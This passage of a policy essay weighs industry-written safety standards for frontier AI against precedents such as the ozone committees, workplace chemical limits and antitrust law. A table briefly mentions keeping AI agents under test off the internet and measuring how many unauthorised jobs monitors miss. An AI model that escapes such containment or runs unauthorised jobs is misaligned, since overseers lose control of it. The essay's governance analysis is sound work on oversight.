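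They argue that standards bodies hear of such developments sooner because the participants are responsible for them. They find it "difficult to imagine these actors being caught off guard" by major advances of their own making. But the attack on Hugging Face a year later caught OpenAI off guard. A company can see an advance coming and still misjudge what it will do, so there is a better argument for using industry's knowledge than for trusting its foresight.

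They give several answers to the charge of capture, some much better than others. One is that companies capture governments too. They cite a study which found that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that regulators can't be captured. But they treat private standards and public regulation as alternatives, even though FINRA combines them.

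They also argue that industry is not united, because chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application sellers have different interests. This is true of AI in general but less true of the planned Authority, whose three founders all train frontier models. One of them, Google, also designs chips, runs a cloud, sells applications and owns part of Anthropic.

Mueller and Yoo also argue that companies that adopt weak standards risk a public backlash and then harsher regulation. This risk deters companies only if they believe the regulation will come. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation in favour of what the president calls "tremendous self-policing". The EU and California pose a more credible threat, but the companies' home government has signalled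 that they need not worry much about regulation.

Mueller and Yoo's best suggestion is to require consensus within each class of participant. Without that rule, a body with 100 participants, 15 of them from civil society, might declare a general consensus even if most of the 15 objected. However, the rule also gives developers a veto, and as with the nine experts arguing over a time limit, a deadlock benefits whoever wants no limit. The rule would block bad standards more reliably than it would produce good ones, unless someone outside the body could impose an interim rule when the classes fail to agree.

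### Engineers who helped to abolish their own materials

The committees that advised on the Montreal Protocol are probably the best example of industry experts serving the public well. Under this 1987 treaty, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. The treaty also required regular expert assessments. From 1989, technical committees on refrigeration, solvents, foams and fire-fighting examined how quickly users could stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. Many committee members were engineers at companies that used these chemicals.

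In its first report, the technology panel concluded that the world could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. Governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate them by that date, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Edward Parson gives the technical committees much of the credit for this speed in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a leading history of the treaty.

The engineers knew things that outsiders would have struggled to find out. Electronics companies used a CFC to clean circuit boards. In 1988 AT&T and a small chemical company, Petroferm, announced a replacement made from terpenes, compounds found in orange peel. Northern Telecom changed its soldering so that many boards didn't need cleaning. Fire-protection engineers realised that most of the halon gas in extinguishing systems escaped through tests, training and leaks, so users could cut emissions by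 testing differently, before anyone had found a substitute.

The committee members had mixed motives, which helped. A company that had solved the problem gained if its competitors had to solve it too, and a company with a substitute to sell gained even more. If one manufacturer told the committee that a change was impossible, another member's engineers might already have made it.

The committees did less well with methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions covering more than a third of its 1991 use. Strawberry and tomato growers had few alternatives that worked as well, and little to gain from finding one early. The treaty was the same and the committees had a similar form, so the difference was probably in what the experts' employers and customers stood to gain.

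### Limits that followed what industry already did

Since the 1940s the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has published limits on chemicals in workplace air. It is a private association, despite its name. It defines these limits, called threshold limit values, as conditions under which nearly all workers may be exposed repeatedly without harm. In 1971 the US government turned the association's 1968 list into law, and many of those limits still apply.

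*Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), by Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem, found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the limits for 104 substances, roughly one in six of those on the list. For 15 of them, the committee's documentation cited nothing else. Castleman and Ziem asked for copies of the communications but mostly failed to get them. They also found that employees of Dow and DuPont, whom the committee listed as consultants, had taken primary responsibility for limits on chemicals their employers made.

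Two years later, in *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), S. A. Roach and S. M. Rappaport tested the limits against the committee's own evidence. They searched its 1976 documentation for studies that reported both people's level of exposure to a chemical and how many of them it had affected. This gave 158 pairs of figures. If the limits protected nearly everyone, the studies at or below the limit should have found few ill effects. Only 11 found none, and in 8 cases everyone exposed had been affected.

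The limits were only slightly related to how often people were harmed, but closely related to the exposures the studies had measured. The 1986 documentation, with 72 usable pairs, showed the same pattern. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had set limits at levels it thought industry could achieve.

The close relation is partly innocent, because factories that aim to meet a limit tend to report exposures near it. Some of the recorded effects were presumably mild, such as irritated eyes. But neither point explains why so many people were affected at levels that should have been safe for nearly everyone.

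The ACGIH replied in 1990 with an article calling for a more balanced appraisal. The committee had a reasonable case on some points. Its company consultants had no vote, the manufacturer was often the only source of data on a new chemical, and the committee's handbook warned readers not to treat the values as fine lines between safe and dangerous. But the consultants could influence the values without a vote, because the voting members relied on what they were told. This is the most worrying precedent for frontier AI, where a committee with no developers on it could still rely on what developers tell it.

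### What made the difference

The ozone and chemical committees differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate one cause. Three differences seem to matter most, and the methyl bromide case helps separate them.

Governments decided to cut CFCs before they asked the engineers how fast it could be done, whereas the ACGIH's committee decided both how much harm each chemical did and how much was tolerable. The ozone engineers could also test their answers in a working factory, while the harm from a solvent might take 20 years to appear. And somebody on the ozone committees usually gained from showing that a pessimistic estimate was wrong. No company gained from a stricter limit on a chemical that only it made, and few growers gained from giving up methyl bromide, even though a treaty required it.

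The table applies this to frontier AI.

| Question for a standard | Who could expose a misleading answer | Closer precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company keep agents under test off the internet? | A rival that already does it | Ozone |
| How few unauthorised jobs can a good monitor miss? | A rival, or a company that sells monitors, if all face the same test | Ozone |
| What level of ability is too dangerous without safeguards? | Hardly anyone without the developers' data | Chemical limits |
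| How fast may capabilities grow? | Hardly anyone, and all the developers have money at stake | Chemical limits |

Developers' engineers should therefore play a large part in writing the first two kinds of rule and a much smaller part in writing the others. They could tell a committee what a limit would cost and whether anyone could measure it. The planned Authority's reported scope includes tests before release, which need rules from both groups. Engineers are well suited to writing the test methods, but not to deciding what score should stop a release.

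### Which safeguards would help

Balanced membership is the usual remedy, and Mueller and Yoo add that a standards body should be open to everyone. But companies can exploit that openness. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring in buildings. Companies that made steel conduit paid for 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to the companies' actions.

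Fixed seats can limit developers' control over a standards body. If a committee has 12 members, four of them from developers, and needs eight votes to pass a rule, the developers can neither pass nor block a rule alone. But they need only one ally to block it, and that ally might be an evaluator who depends on a developer for access. The other seats therefore need to include people whose work doesn't depend on the developers' goodwill.

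Disclosure of interests, which critics wanted from the UN's panel, takes little effort and lets outsiders object. Recusal, in which a member with a conflict steps aside, works well for decisions about a single company. In the 1970s a senior member of an American engineering society's boiler committee worked for a company that dominated the market for a safety device. He helped to draft an inquiry to the committee. The committee's reply cast doubt on a competitor's device, and his company's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. Recusal would have dealt with this case, but it can't deal with a capability threshold, because every developer has an interest in where it is set and all of them would have to step aside.

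Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common budget instead of each paying for its own assessment. With only three contributors, this does little to protect a body's independence, since each can still threaten to withdraw a third of the money. FINRA's members, by contrast, must pay to stay in business. A frontier AI body that can't compel payment could ask for five years' funding in advance, which would at least let it publish an unwelcome standard without losing the money for next year's salaries.

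Published evidence would have exposed the problem with the chemical limits much earlier. The ACGIH now uses unpublished data only if the owner lets it release the data on request. Frontier developers would sometimes have good reasons to refuse, because details of a dangerous test could help an attacker. In those cases, a government institute could examine the data and state publicly whether they support the number. If the developer won't allow that either, the committee should leave the data out.

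Appeals normally protect the companies that a body punishes. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their private wires to a Texas dealer, Harold Silver, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. A frontier standards body would owe its members the same fairness. But the more likely fault is a rule that is too weak, and no member will appeal against that. Outside researchers, or people harmed by a model, should be able to challenge a rule as too weak and receive a reasoned answer.

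Outside supervision matters most because all these safeguards depend on somebody being able to enforce them. A body that writes its own rules on conflicts of interest can also waive them. The SEC can reject or amend FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties, but the Authority, as reported, would have no supervisor with these powers. The obvious candidate in the US government is CAISI, but it has no power to reject anybody's rules.

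The White House has so far supervised the September accord mainly by setting deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed it agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies are apparently writing these standards themselves, and the auditors could be hired up to a month before the standards are ready.

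### When rivals may agree on safety

Competitors who agree on rules must also consider the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, but they judge most technical standards by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

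Rules on AI safety carry different levels of antitrust risk. Sharing information about attacks is fairly low-risk. Antitrust experts quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* pointed to an earlier official statement that allows companies to share information on cybersecurity. Ball is more cautious and thinks developers need a public or private intermediary to exchange safety research without breaking the law. A common method for testing models is probably low-risk too, if companies remain free to do more.

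An agreement to slow down is much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule under which American engineers refused to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that an industry cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and developers make a similar argument about the race to build AI.

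Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He says they could have stressed the joint development of safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and count as lawful "ancillary restraints", meaning limits that a legitimate joint project needs. Bergmayer's advice seems wise for a standards body whatever a court would decide, because outsiders can check compliance with a protocol that defines when a model is ready, but not with a promise to go slower.

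A safety standard can also be illegal for being too weak. Carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A frontier standard should therefore set a minimum and leave every developer free to exceed it. An agreement among members not to adopt stricter safeguards would be bad for safety and probably unlawful.

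The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four subscribers to the companies' chatbots, who claim that an agreement to slow development would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to private companies arranging it. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, and the law generally protects such requests.

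The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that any agreement existed, because leaders can praise one another's essays without agreeing to anything. But even a weak case can frighten a company's lawyers, since successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a court found that an agreement had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, damages of $240 million would become $720 million.

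The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the antitrust liability of standards bodies. A body that registers its work faces only single damages instead of the usual triple, and courts must weigh the work's benefits. These protections apply only to organisations with openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, so a body run by three developers might not qualify. They also cover the organisation but not the companies that take part. Holland & Knight calls such protection only partial, but it gives the Authority's founders a self-interested reason to adopt several of the safeguards above.

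Amodei asked the government in September for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation could keep out new competitors while the exemption let established ones cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

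The critics are right to oppose a broad antitrust exemption, which would remove one of the few outside checks on a standards body run by developers. The case for a narrow exemption is also weak while companies can already share safety information without one. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The letter would not stop private lawsuits, but requesting it would force the companies to write down what they meant to agree on.

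Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because developers that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. By 30 November Amodei was asking for legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which republishes an Axios article, lists his proposals to Congress, including mandatory audits, embedded evaluators and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. He also suggested that the government might have the power to block training or releases. Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that both companies' leaders cited their recent decisions to hold back models.

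David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that would ruin small ones. A $5 million audit would consume 0.01% of a developer's revenue if it earned $50 billion, but half of a start-up's revenue if it earned $10 million. A revenue threshold like California's $500 million would exempt the start-up. It would also exempt a small company that released a dangerous model for anyone to download, and safety advocates have long worried about such models. A law that applied above a certain level of capability would cover that company, but somebody would first have to set the level.
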